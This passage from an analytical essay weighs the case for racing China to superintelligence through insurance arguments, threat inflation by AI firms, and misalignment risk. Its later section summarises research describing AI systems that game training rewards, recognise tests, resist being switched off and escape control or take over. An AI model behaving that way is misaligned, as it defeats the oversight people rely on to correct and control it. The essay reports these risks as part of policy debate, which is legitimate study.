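| Action threshold | about 9% | about 0.5% |

Part of this difference arises because a permanent loss is a bigger loss. Sunstein points out that irreversibility often matters only because it makes a harm more serious. To see the separate effect of learning, suppose that the damage would be permanent but that officials had to commit now to either guarding or trusting for ten years. Guarding would have an expected loss of 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 units, against 7.6 for trusting, so they should trust the rival. If they could instead commit to guarding for only one year, they should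 do so, because they could stop afterwards if the rival proved peaceful.

The argument therefore depends on officials learning something while they wait. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes, delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. A year of intelligence work might reveal how many AI chips a rival has bought, but not what its leaders would do with superintelligence. If officials expected to be just as uncertain every year, they would have no reason to treat their precautions as temporary, and they should compare all the downsides of keeping them indefinitely with all the harm that could come from missing a real threat.

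A second difficulty is that precautions can be irreversible too. Sunstein's example is climate change, where cutting fossil fuel use might increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. Money spent on cleaner technology also can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small, so some economists have concluded that uncertainty about the climate justifies investing less in cutting emissions, though Sunstein disagrees. In AI, a government can't recover most of what it spends on a crash programme, it may not get another chance at a treaty it turned down, and it could lose control of the system it builds.

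Option value therefore supports some hawkish policies better than others. A government that protects its laboratories' secrets, monitors its rival and maintains a supply of chips can still choose between racing and restraint next year, but it may soon lose that choice if it races to build superintelligence.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed argument of this kind in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first because they would otherwise risk everything.

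Most of the essay is about how bad a miss would be. Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition defeated it in 100 hours on the ground, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated scientists would do decades of military research in a much shorter time. The leading country might even be able to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

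He also argues that the loss could be permanent. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and uprisings, but one with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police officers with robots that never disobey. Other researchers dispute whether a lead in AI would last long enough for any of this to happen.

This is an insurance argument because Aschenbrenner claimed to know little about China's intentions. He wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), and allowed that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. But he did not want to rely on that, given its mass detention of Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan. He rated China's best language models as comparable, at most, to those of second-tier American laboratories, but thought China could catch up by building power stations faster and stealing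 American research. He concluded that the United States should "operate under the assumption" that it would face an all-out Chinese effort.

An official could adopt that assumption for planning without believing that such an effort was likely, so it is a good example of caution. But Aschenbrenner also predicts that Chinese leaders will recognise the importance of AGI as the technology improves and respond with an extraordinary effort to compete. Those are factual claims, and they may be biased or wrong however high the stakes are.

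Aschenbrenner also warned that the failure to protect AI research would soon be irreversible, because key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Secrecy clearly has option value, since a laboratory can publish its research later but cannot undo a leak. The 24 months ended in June 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's report that year attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, which is different from stealing the research behind them.

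Aschenbrenner gives no figures for the probability of hostility or for the harm that a miss or a false alarm would do. He acknowledges that a close race would be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a large American lead would buy time for safety work. If he is right, racing would have benefits even against a peaceful rival, which would reduce F and lower the threshold further. If he is wrong, F could be very large.

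Officials have made the argument much more briefly. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the loser would lose everything, but it leaves out how likely China is to try to win and what the United States would give up by racing if China did not.

The formula also runs into trouble if everything is at stake. As M grows without limit, F / (F + M) falls towards zero, so even a tiny chance of hostility would justify guarding. Johnson and colleagues trace this kind of reasoning to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who argued that people should believe in God because they had everything to gain and nothing to lose. A standard objection to Pascal is that other gods might punish the same belief. Similarly, if racing could also lead to an unlimited loss, F would be unlimited too and the formula would no longer give an answer. Officials would have to go back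 to asking how likely each disaster was.

Sunstein suggests that people who object to the extinction of a species often mean that it is different in kind from anything they might receive in exchange, not that it is infinitely valuable. Many people would feel the same about their country's freedom. This makes M hard to express in the same units as F, but we still need to ask how likely the loss is and what we would have to give up to prevent it.

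Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. If so, some officials may do too little to guard against an unlikely disaster even while they exaggerate more familiar threats.

### Can a false belief be good insurance?

An official could accept the insurance argument and still believe, accurately, that her country's rival was probably peaceful. Some researchers go further and defend an exaggerated belief in the rival's hostility.

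Johnson and colleagues call their version error management theory. They argue that if one kind of mistake harmed our ancestors more than another, natural selection may have given us minds that lean towards the less harmful one. Biologists have a similar idea called the life-dinner principle, which says that an animal loses a meal if it flees too readily but its life if it flees too rarely. In a mathematical model from 1992, animals that overestimated the danger from predators died less often than those that judged it accurately.

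Even when the costs are so unequal, a person could judge the danger accurately and still act carefully, as a pedestrian looks both ways without believing that a car is coming. Johnson and colleagues reply that the calculation this requires is often too slow and taxing for a brain. Natural selection also works by modifying what already exists, so it may produce a skewed belief because that was the easiest change to make. They cite a model in which overconfident competitors behave just like fully informed, rational ones who add a fixed allowance for risk to every decision. The overconfident competitors do equally well with much less information.

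The theory also has a version for states. Johnson and colleagues cite Tetlock's *Social Psychology and World Politics* (1998), a review of how psychology applies to international relations. According to their summary, it is better for a state to overestimate the chance that others are aggressive, and arm in response, than to assume they are harmless and risk exploitation or attack. This fits one of the review's general themes, that habits of mind that look dysfunctional in a laboratory may be useful in relations between states. But Johnson and colleagues classify this part of their evidence as "narrative logic", meaning that Tetlock argued the point in words and did not test it with a model or an experiment.

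In *Psychology and International Relations Theory*, Goldgeier and Tetlock (2001) suggest two replies that realists might make to the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose work implies that the attribution error makes false alarms more common than misses. Realists are scholars who see world politics as a contest for power or security among states that have nobody else to protect them. They might say that most states really are expansionist, so suspicion would usually be correct. Or they might say that misses are so much worse than false alarms that it is worth making the attribution error often. Only the second reply is an insurance argument, because the first denies that suspicious officials are making many mistakes.

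Goldgeier and Tetlock's example is how George H. W. Bush's administration responded when Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, offered to cooperate. In 1989 the administration announced a "strategic pause", and many officials were slow to accept that Soviet policy had fundamentally changed. A realist would say that adjusting faster was too risky because being wrong would have been so harmful. That is a good defence of the pause, which gave the administration time to learn more, but a weaker defence of the belief, common in the White House, that Gorbachev's offers were a trick to make the West relax. An official could have thought Gorbachev was probably sincere and still wanted to wait.

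Johnson later defended the attribution error more fully in his book *Strategic Instincts*. In the review *Leveraging evolved instincts*, Blumstein (2021), a co-author of Johnson's on the 2013 paper, says the book treats the error as a cautious habit that helps states identify threats, prepare for war and find allies. The book's main case study is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s, which Johnson presents as a disaster that followed when British leaders failed to make the usual error. But Hitler was hostile, so any tendency to assume hostility would look wise in that case. To show that the habit is useful overall, Johnson would also need to count the harm it does when the rival is peaceful. He acknowledges that it can cause failures, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

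### The 2007 exchange between Hanson and Kahneman and Renshon

Robin Hanson had raised the same issue with Kahneman and Renshon soon after their *Foreign Policy* article appeared. In *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, a January 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he accepted that war is bad for the world but asked whether hawkish biases might be good for the nation that has them. He reasoned that overconfidence must sometimes have led our ancestors into bad decisions, but that it probably also made them look strong to others. He saw no reason it should not do the same for countries.

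*Foreign Policy* then invited him to write a letter, which he posted on Overcoming Bias along with the reply. He argued that inaccurate beliefs do not necessarily lead to bad outcomes. The best salespeople believe in their product whatever its quality, he wrote, and the best lawyers believe that their guilty clients are innocent. Biases may help people in a conflict by instantly signalling their intentions, resolve and abilities, so nations might be better off biased. He acknowledged that "we could be too biased, or not biased enough". Until somebody worked out which, Kahneman and Renshon could not know that hawks were more persuasive than they deserved to be.

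Kahneman and Renshon replied that people sometimes use evolutionary arguments naively, to argue that the mind is perfect. Human thinking evolved when people lived in bands of fewer than 100. They wrote that even if evolution had given those people just the right level of aggressiveness towards other small bands, that would be no reason to think the same instincts were still perfect in an age of world wars, ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons.

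Hanson complained, with some justification, that they had answered a claim he had not made, since he had written explicitly in his letter that biases are not ideal for every situation. But their point about nuclear weapons is still a serious problem for his argument. A false alarm that might have led to a wasted evening or a fight in a small band could lead to a war that kills millions between nuclear powers. Johnson and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Hanson's general approach, later made much the same point, warning that the consequences and probabilities of errors are likely to be very different now.

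Hanson then tried to work out how much of the hawkish tilt was error. He gave about 50% weight to the possibility that Kahneman and Renshon had good reasons to think it was mostly a mistake, either because it never suited our ancestors' circumstances or because it does not suit ours. He split the other 50% equally between two explanations that treat the tilt as more adaptation than error. One, which he credited to Bryan Caplan, was that hawkish talk helps the individual, because other members of the group take it as a sign of loyalty, but does not help the group. The other was that the tilt helps the whole group, much as a bias can help a person deal with others.

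Hanson made clear that these were guesses and said that a further response could change them. But they show that his position was far from a defence of hawkish policy. If the tilt mainly helps officials look loyal, it benefits them while their country bears the burden of the insurance. Only the last explanation, to which he gave about 25%, would make the tilt good for the nation as a whole.

Even that explanation differs somewhat from the insurance argument, because Hanson thought biased people gain by impressing others, whereas insurance works by reducing the chance of missing a serious threat. A country that overrated its own strength might deter an attack, but it might also fail to prepare for one. His argument is also mainly about self-confidence, and it gives little reason to think a country benefits from exaggerating its rival's hostility.

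### Where the argument stops

The formula for the action threshold justifies acting as if a rival might be hostile, but not raising the estimate of p. The low threshold already accounts for the harm a miss would do, so an official who also exaggerates the danger counts that harm twice.

This can easily happen in a large organisation. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of hostility, and an analyst, her director and a minister each double the figure to be safe. The president will see 8%. If his threshold for a crash programme is 5%, he will order one that even a very cautious person would have rejected on the original estimate.

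A false belief also affects decisions it was never meant to influence, because people tend to carry beliefs from one decision to the next. A low threshold affects only the decision it is set for. The official's 10% estimate of the chance of hostility was enough to justify a crash programme but not sabotage. If she had talked herself into believing 50%, she would still have made the right decision about the programme, but she would also have supported attacking the rival's data centres, because the threshold for that policy was 40%.

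False beliefs also undermine the argument from option value, which assumes that officials will stop guarding if they learn that the rival is peaceful. Goldgeier and Tetlock note that people, including experts, are often too slow to change their minds after unexpected events, especially when nobody can know what would have happened under a different policy. An official who reads every reassuring sign as a trick will keep guarding whatever she learns, so a precaution meant to be temporary will become permanent.

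The case for false beliefs is therefore strongest when people can't make an accurate calculation. An animal that hears a rustle in the grass has no time to weigh running against staying. Officials may sometimes be in a similar position, for example if they have ten minutes to decide whether a rival has launched an AI-assisted cyberattack. Even then, a false alarm could be disastrous. For most AI policy decisions, officials have analysts, computers and months to think. That removes the main reason Johnson and colleagues give for relying on a skewed belief, though they may still get the answer wrong.

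Officials who can't put a reliable probability on what China's leaders would do with superintelligence can still use more time to adopt an explicit rule, such as planning for an all-out Chinese effort until they have good evidence against one. They can debate the rule openly and change it later, and none of them has to believe that the effort is under way. A defender of the tilt might object that more time does not help because nobody can estimate the probability reliably, which is a fair criticism of precise figures like 5% but not of a rule that doesn't use them.

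An official may find it harder to win public support for an expensive programme if she admits that the threat is unlikely. Blumstein suggests that governments which need citizens to cooperate can exploit people's bias against outsiders, and an official might similarly exaggerate the danger from China. But she would then be deliberately misleading the public, and she would still need an accurate estimate of the threat herself to judge whether the programme was worthwhile.

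## The view that the tilt serves those who promote it

Officials who exaggerate a rival's hostility to win support for a programme may know they are exaggerating, in which case their public alarm is neither bias nor caution. Some critics think much of the talk about Chinese AI is deliberate exaggeration of this kind, and that companies, agencies and politicians promote it because it brings them contracts, budgets or lighter regulation.

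Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, attacked the idea that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive advantage in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He thinks the idea misdescribes what China is doing, and that it is dangerous because governments that believe in such a race may start one. His paper *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), written with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who spread the idea and what they wanted. Lu set out much of the argument for general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

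### How companies used the race argument

Lu covers the period from 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, to the second Trump administration. The evidence is mostly public statements by companies and their allies in newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to the government. They used the same warning about China to support very different requests.

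| Who gave the warning | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate in 2018 | Restrictions would make America fall behind Chinese competitors | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, to a House subcommittee | China was spending three times more on AI | More military use of AI |
| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | California's safety bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead | No compulsory safety testing |
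| American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, 2025 | A patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws |
| OpenAI, commenting on the AI Action Plan | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments and used it to support every proposal. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, said it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

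Some of those who gave these warnings also benefited from military spending. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Palantir, a defence contractor whose chief executive had said that either America or its adversaries would own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Two years later he founded a military drone company, as Responsible Statecraft points out, although he intended its drones for Ukraine to use against Russia.

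Lu concludes that Silicon Valley has overstated the race, and that the story of a race has distorted debate about AI rules in both countries and made international cooperation harder. But Lu accepts that some of the story's advocates are sincere.

In these examples, people with a stake in the race argument used it often and for almost any purpose, but they may still have believed it. Two years before his testimony, Zuckerberg went jogging around Tiananmen Square while he was courting the Chinese government, so his concern about China appeared when it became useful to him. But Facebook was still blocked in China in 2018, and he may have learned from the experience. To distinguish self-interest from sincere belief, a researcher would need to compare speakers who stood to gain from the argument with similar people who did not.

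Critics of the tilt also have some ties to organisations that influenced policy. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Lu credits with helping to shape the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports.

### Snyder's theory of threat exaggeration

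The political scientist Jack Snyder had already explained much older cases in this way. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), he asked why great powers so often harm themselves by expanding too far. He argued that groups with a narrow interest in conquest, military preparations or economic self-sufficiency cannot prevail alone, so they trade support for one another's programmes, a practice political scientists call logrolling. They then justify the whole package as necessary for the nation's survival, and often come to believe this themselves.

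These groups tend to win arguments because they control the information. Snyder (2003) explains in *Imperial Temptations* that before the First World War, the German army and navy had internal documents that exposed serious gaps in their plans for attack, but civilians never saw these documents and lacked the expertise to criticise what the military said in public. The directors of Krupp, a steelmaker, subsidised the belligerent German Navy League. In imperial Japan, experts on a civilian planning board promptly lost their jobs after the board pointed out contradictions in the militarists' worldview.

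Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses economics to explain why the public does not push back. If a programme is worth $10 billion to one company, that comes to about $77 for each of the roughly 130 million American households. The company has good reason to hire experts and lobbyists, but hardly any household would spend a week studying missile intelligence to save $77. Friedman expects governments to respond most aggressively to a threat when the benefits of responding go to a few and the costs are spread thinly across everyone.

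AI fits this description fairly well. A handful of companies know what the most advanced American systems can do, intelligence agencies hold much of what the government knows about Chinese ones, and voters can't check either. The fit isn't perfect, because Snyder was explaining empires that kept expanding after the evidence showed that expansion was making them less safe. Nobody yet has comparable evidence about the results of an AI race.

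### Lovely, Gwern and the commission report

The congressional commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style programme is a good test case because the commission's case for it is public. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the commission's report on the day it was published, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the sections that recommend racing to build it. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found no evidence for this in the report, and noted that Reuters had printed the claim unchallenged in a short article that far more people would read.

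He also found elementary mistakes. The commissioners referred to a product called ChatGPT-3, which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model when it is a company. Their definition of AGI mixed matching human abilities with surpassing them, so it was unclear what their programme was supposed to achieve.

Lovely asked why the commissioners had left out their evidence that China was racing, if they had solid evidence. He did not claim to know that China wasn't. Some of the evidence may have been secret, but Helberg's statement is still hard to defend as caution, because someone who wanted to guard against a Chinese AGI programme would only need to say that there might be one.

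The lack of evidence doesn't prove that hawks manufactured the race, though, because honest people also make claims they can't support. The mistakes about ChatGPT make honest error more likely, since they suggest the authors knew little about AI. A claim of self-interest needs separate evidence. Lu reports that Helberg is an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, which gives one commissioner a possible motive, but the others voted for the report too.

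Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, took the criticism further in a reply to Lovely on the forum LessWrong. Gwern cited the commentator Steve Hsu, who reported after meetings in Shanghai and Beijing that nobody there was interested in an AI arms race. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, and his account carries some extra weight because it runs against that message.

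Gwern's main question was what the United States would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. Chinese leaders would then know that AGI was possible and start a crash programme of their own. The United States could try to wreck that programme by hacking or air strikes, license its technology to China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrived. If the United States was unwilling to attack, it would have gained little. Gwern thought that planning to ask the AGI for a better idea was unserious, because it might only suggest options that the government had already refused. Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that a year's lead could make the United States militarily unbeatable, but the country would still have to use that power or threaten to.

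Gwern compared this with the original Manhattan Project, which continued after its leaders should have realised that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Its scientists had set out to beat Hitler to the bomb, but finished it after that reason had gone. Friedman's theory would predict something similar, since he argues that groups whose budgets depend on a threat will keep promoting it after it fades, or find another like it.

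### The chip makers' opposite interest

Alarm about China does not seem to serve the whole AI industry. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers rely on, has spent years trying to sell more of them to China. It has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology.

The controls have loosened considerably since the Biden administration introduced them in October 2022. The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipping its H20 chip (Becher, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). That December, President Trump allowed vetted Chinese customers to buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue (Priyadarshini, 2025, *Trump clears Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales to China*). In January 2026, the Commerce Department added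 a third-party review and limited China to half as many chips as American customers bought (Associated Press, in Newsday).

Few chips seem to have reached China as a result. An American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). CSIS's *Export Controls* attributes the lack of meaningful shipments to restrictions by both governments. It also notes that Washington has used the controls to raise revenue and as leverage in trade talks, so lobbying is not the only possible reason for the loosening.

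Chipmakers have lobbied heavily over exports. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel led a $10 million campaign for sales to China and spoke to officials several times a day. In September, Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had also tried to remove or soften limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill.

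Nvidia presents selling chips to China as a way to beat China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them (both in EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Each position suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them. But people who sincerely want America to win could also disagree about whether selling chips helps.

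Friedman's theory can accommodate Nvidia, because he expects exporters to play down a threat if the response would lose them a market. He also expects a more balanced debate when a policy has both big winners and big losers, which is roughly what has happened with chips. On his reasoning, exaggeration should meet the least resistance when companies cite China to escape safety rules, because the risks of weaker rules are spread across everyone. But the theory explains Huang's reassurance as easily as Wang's alarm, so it cannot by itself account for a general tilt towards suspicion. The interests that gain from alarm would also have to outweigh those that lose from it, and nobody in this debate has measured whether they do.

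### Interested claims can still be true

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. In 2026 OpenAI reported that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) connects the report to the fight over data centres. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if opponents of data centres seem to be repeating Chinese propaganda. It was also unusually well placed to detect the operations, because the people behind them were using its models. Having information that others lack makes it easier for a company to exaggerate, but it can also make the company the best source of evidence.

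Profit is an unreliable sign of insincerity for a similar reason. Shortly after he published *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Lu describes the race narrative as a lucrative investment thesis for him. But somebody who expected superintelligence soon would probably buy the same shares. The investments suggest he believes his forecast about AI. They are weak evidence of his view of China, because they would profit from a boom in data centres whether or not China was racing.

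Some hawks also have no obvious commercial stake. Jason Matheny, who helped create the 2022 chip controls, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Senator Elizabeth Warren has attacked Nvidia for putting profit ahead of national security. Friedman would add that think-tank analysts need threats too, because threats bring them more invitations to testify and more chances of a government job. But the Americans and Beijing residents who overrated imaginary neighbours in psychologists' experiments had no contracts or careers to protect, so people can clearly be suspicious without self-interest, though it may amplify their suspicion.

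### Why dishonesty needs a different cure

If officials misjudge China in good faith, more intelligence and corrections for known biases should help them revise their estimates. Neither would sway someone who chose the policy first and then cited the threat to justify it. If new evidence showed that China was not racing, a lobbyist who wanted looser copyright rules would still want them and would look for another argument.

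Friedman thinks scholars blame misperception too often. This explanation is flattering to them because it implies that they can help leaders see clearly. It also leads to remedies, such as better analysis, that threaten no powerful organisation. Dishonesty is also harder to study than misperception because people hide it.

Deliberate exaggeration and honest error can look identical from outside. Friedman points out that people can inflate a threat without lying, by describing a disaster vividly and leaving out how unlikely it is. He compares this to frightening someone on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire with stories of avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. An official prone to pseudo-certainty would leave out the same probability by accident. Telling the two apart would require finding out what officials said in private, or whether they corrected themselves once somebody supplied the probability.

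Those who make a hawkish claim and those who hear it may also need different remedies. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Lu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Whatever Altman believed, an official with independent sources could check the claim before funding the company, while a member of Congress who had only the company's word could repeat it in good faith.

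Exaggeration can turn into sincere belief over time. Snyder writes that Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers knew they were manipulating the public, but that the next generation of Germans believed the nationalist ideology completely. By then, exposing the original motives would have changed few minds, and Snyder found that such entrenched myths also made states slower to learn from evidence. Independent assessments of Chinese AI are therefore likely to do the most good early, while people who hear the warnings are still deciding whether to believe them.

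## The view that misalignment risk removes the justification

Some critics of the hawkish tilt think that racing to superintelligence would be a mistake even if every warning about China were sincere and accurate, because the winner might be unable to control what it had built. Hawks fear irreversible domination by a rival, but a loss of control would be irreversible too, and a state might cause one by trying to avoid domination.

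Rendall and colleagues address this argument to scholars of international relations, most of whom have studied only narrower uses of AI. A state that races could lose or provoke a war, as in past arms races. They argue that the new risk is that people could lose control of AI altogether. A state with a decisive advantage might rule the others, but if its superintelligence escaped, the AI could end up in charge instead. They call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

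Their concern begins with training, where developers use rewards that only approximate what people want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Good behaviour in training is also little evidence of a system's goals, because many different goals would produce it and frontier systems can often recognise tests. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, for example by taking resources they needed, and almost any goal would give it a reason to stop people from switching it off.

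Rendall and colleagues do not claim that this will happen. They quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. But they think it would be foolish to ignore the danger, even if fears of it are probably unfounded. Hawks make the same insurance argument about the rival. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make the danger worse by leaving less time and money for safety research and encouraging secrecy.

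### Two losses in one calculation

A government might race anyway, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows with an example. American officials are about to build superintelligence and think there is a 10% chance that they will lose control of it. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they abstain, and that China would then either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. The paper assumes that a state which cares above all about its own survival would find loss of control and a rival's decisive advantage equally terrible. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and abstaining a 20% chance, so the officials build, even though this also endangers everyone else.

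The answer can change if loss of control is worse than domination. Let E be the loss if people lose control of superintelligence, and D the loss if the rival dominates. Let q be the chance that whoever builds it loses control, and r the chance that the rival builds it if the state abstains. For now, assume that building first stops the rival from building at all. The expected loss from building is q × E. The expected loss from abstaining is r × (q × E + (1 − q) × D), because a rival that builds will either lose control or dominate. Abstaining is therefore better when

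E / D > ((1 − q) / q) × (r / (1 − r)).

In Katzke and Futerman's example, q is 10% and r, the chance that China would build, is 20%, so the right-hand side is 9 × 0.25, or 2.25. An official who thought loss of control was three times as bad as Chinese domination should therefore abstain. But if she put r at 90%, the right-hand side would be 9 × 9, or 81, and she should abstain only if she thought loss of control was more than 81 times as bad. Abstaining offers little protection when a rival is almost sure to build anyway, because the rival's system could escape control as easily as hers.

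Rearranging the inequality gives an action threshold. Racing is the better choice when

r > (q × E) / (q × E + (1 − q) × D).

This has the same form as F / (F + M), the simple threshold behind the insurance argument, except that the loss from a false alarm now includes the chance of catastrophe that a state accepts in order to beat a rival who was never going to build. (Here the threshold applies to the chance that the rival builds, which differs slightly from the chance that it is hostile. A peaceful country might build superintelligence for profit.)

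The threshold varies enormously with the assumptions:

| Chance that a builder loses control | Threshold if loss of control is as bad as domination | If it is 10 times as bad | If it is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 81% | 98% |

Misalignment risk therefore does not always remove the justification for racing. Someone who thinks that control will be fairly easy, or that domination would be nearly as bad as extinction, can accept the whole calculation and still want to race.

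Bias can do more harm here than in the simple insurance argument. There, the threshold was 5%, so an official who overestimated a 10% chance of hostility still made the right decision. But if the threshold is 53% and the evidence supports a 20% chance of China building, an official who believes the chance is 90% will race when she should abstain. Critics of the tilt can make the opposite mistake. If r is 50% and loss of control is 10 times as bad as domination, racing is better if q is below about 9%, so a critic who inflated a 5% risk to 15% would wrongly abstain.

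No evidence can settle how much worse E is than D. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who worry that officials with this preference could accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

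The formula also leaves out the benefits of a superintelligence that stays under control, which favour building, and the risk of war, which favours abstaining. It treats r as fixed whatever the state does.

### The trap in a decisive advantage

Hawks usually say that a state must build superintelligence first because the winner will gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this assumption, the main one in the hawks' case, makes loss of control a bigger danger. A system that could overwhelm any army could also overwhelm the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's existence. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

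They think the assumption also makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to build similar systems or interfere with the leader's. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires an extremely fast jump in ability, for example because AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Engineers would then have very little time to test whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked. Competition would also tempt governments to move resources from controlling AI to making it more capable.

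The point about likelihood is the stronger of the two. The choice between racing and abstaining depends on the ratio of E to D, and a decisive advantage makes domination worse too, so increasing both might not change the choice. A higher q always favours abstaining if it applies equally to both countries. Katzke and Futerman accept that a leader might pull away slowly, but think this unlikely because its rivals would anticipate it. A hawk could dispute that, but Leopold Aschenbrenner would find it harder, because in *Situational Awareness* he predicts a rapid intelligence explosion and expects "extreme safety risks" during it.

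Katzke and Futerman argue that even a state that could control its system would face other dangers. A rival that believed the system would give a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, and the United States might lose the democracy it had entered the race to defend.

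This argument works only against people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general lead in technology, which their argument does not rule out. A hawk who supported chip controls for ordinary military reasons could agree with nearly everything they say.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

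A hawk might agree that a race would be terrible for both countries and still think it inevitable. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of superintelligence turn the race into a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with these payoffs for one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
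|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table gives the column player's payoff first in each cell. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.)

Let t be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10t on average, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding back is better if t is above 1/9, about 11%. On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

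Katzke and Futerman do not claim that the numbers are realistic. They argue more generally that a state needs less trust when mutual restraint is much better than a mutual race, so inspectors would not have to catch every violation. But how much trust a state needs also depends on how much worse it is to be exploited than to race. If being exploited were worth −100 instead of 0, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a state would have to be about 93% sure of its rival before holding back. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race might end in war or loss of control, and so would be nearly as bad as being exploited. If a mutual race were worth −99, the trust needed would fall back to 11%. The two sides can therefore agree that the race is a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether to trust China.

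Verification could supply some of that trust. Arms control is rare partly because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to police than most AI, because it would require enormous data centres that satellites can spot and because no economy would depend on it yet. They admit that policing it could become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which suggests that verification would get harder the longer governments waited.

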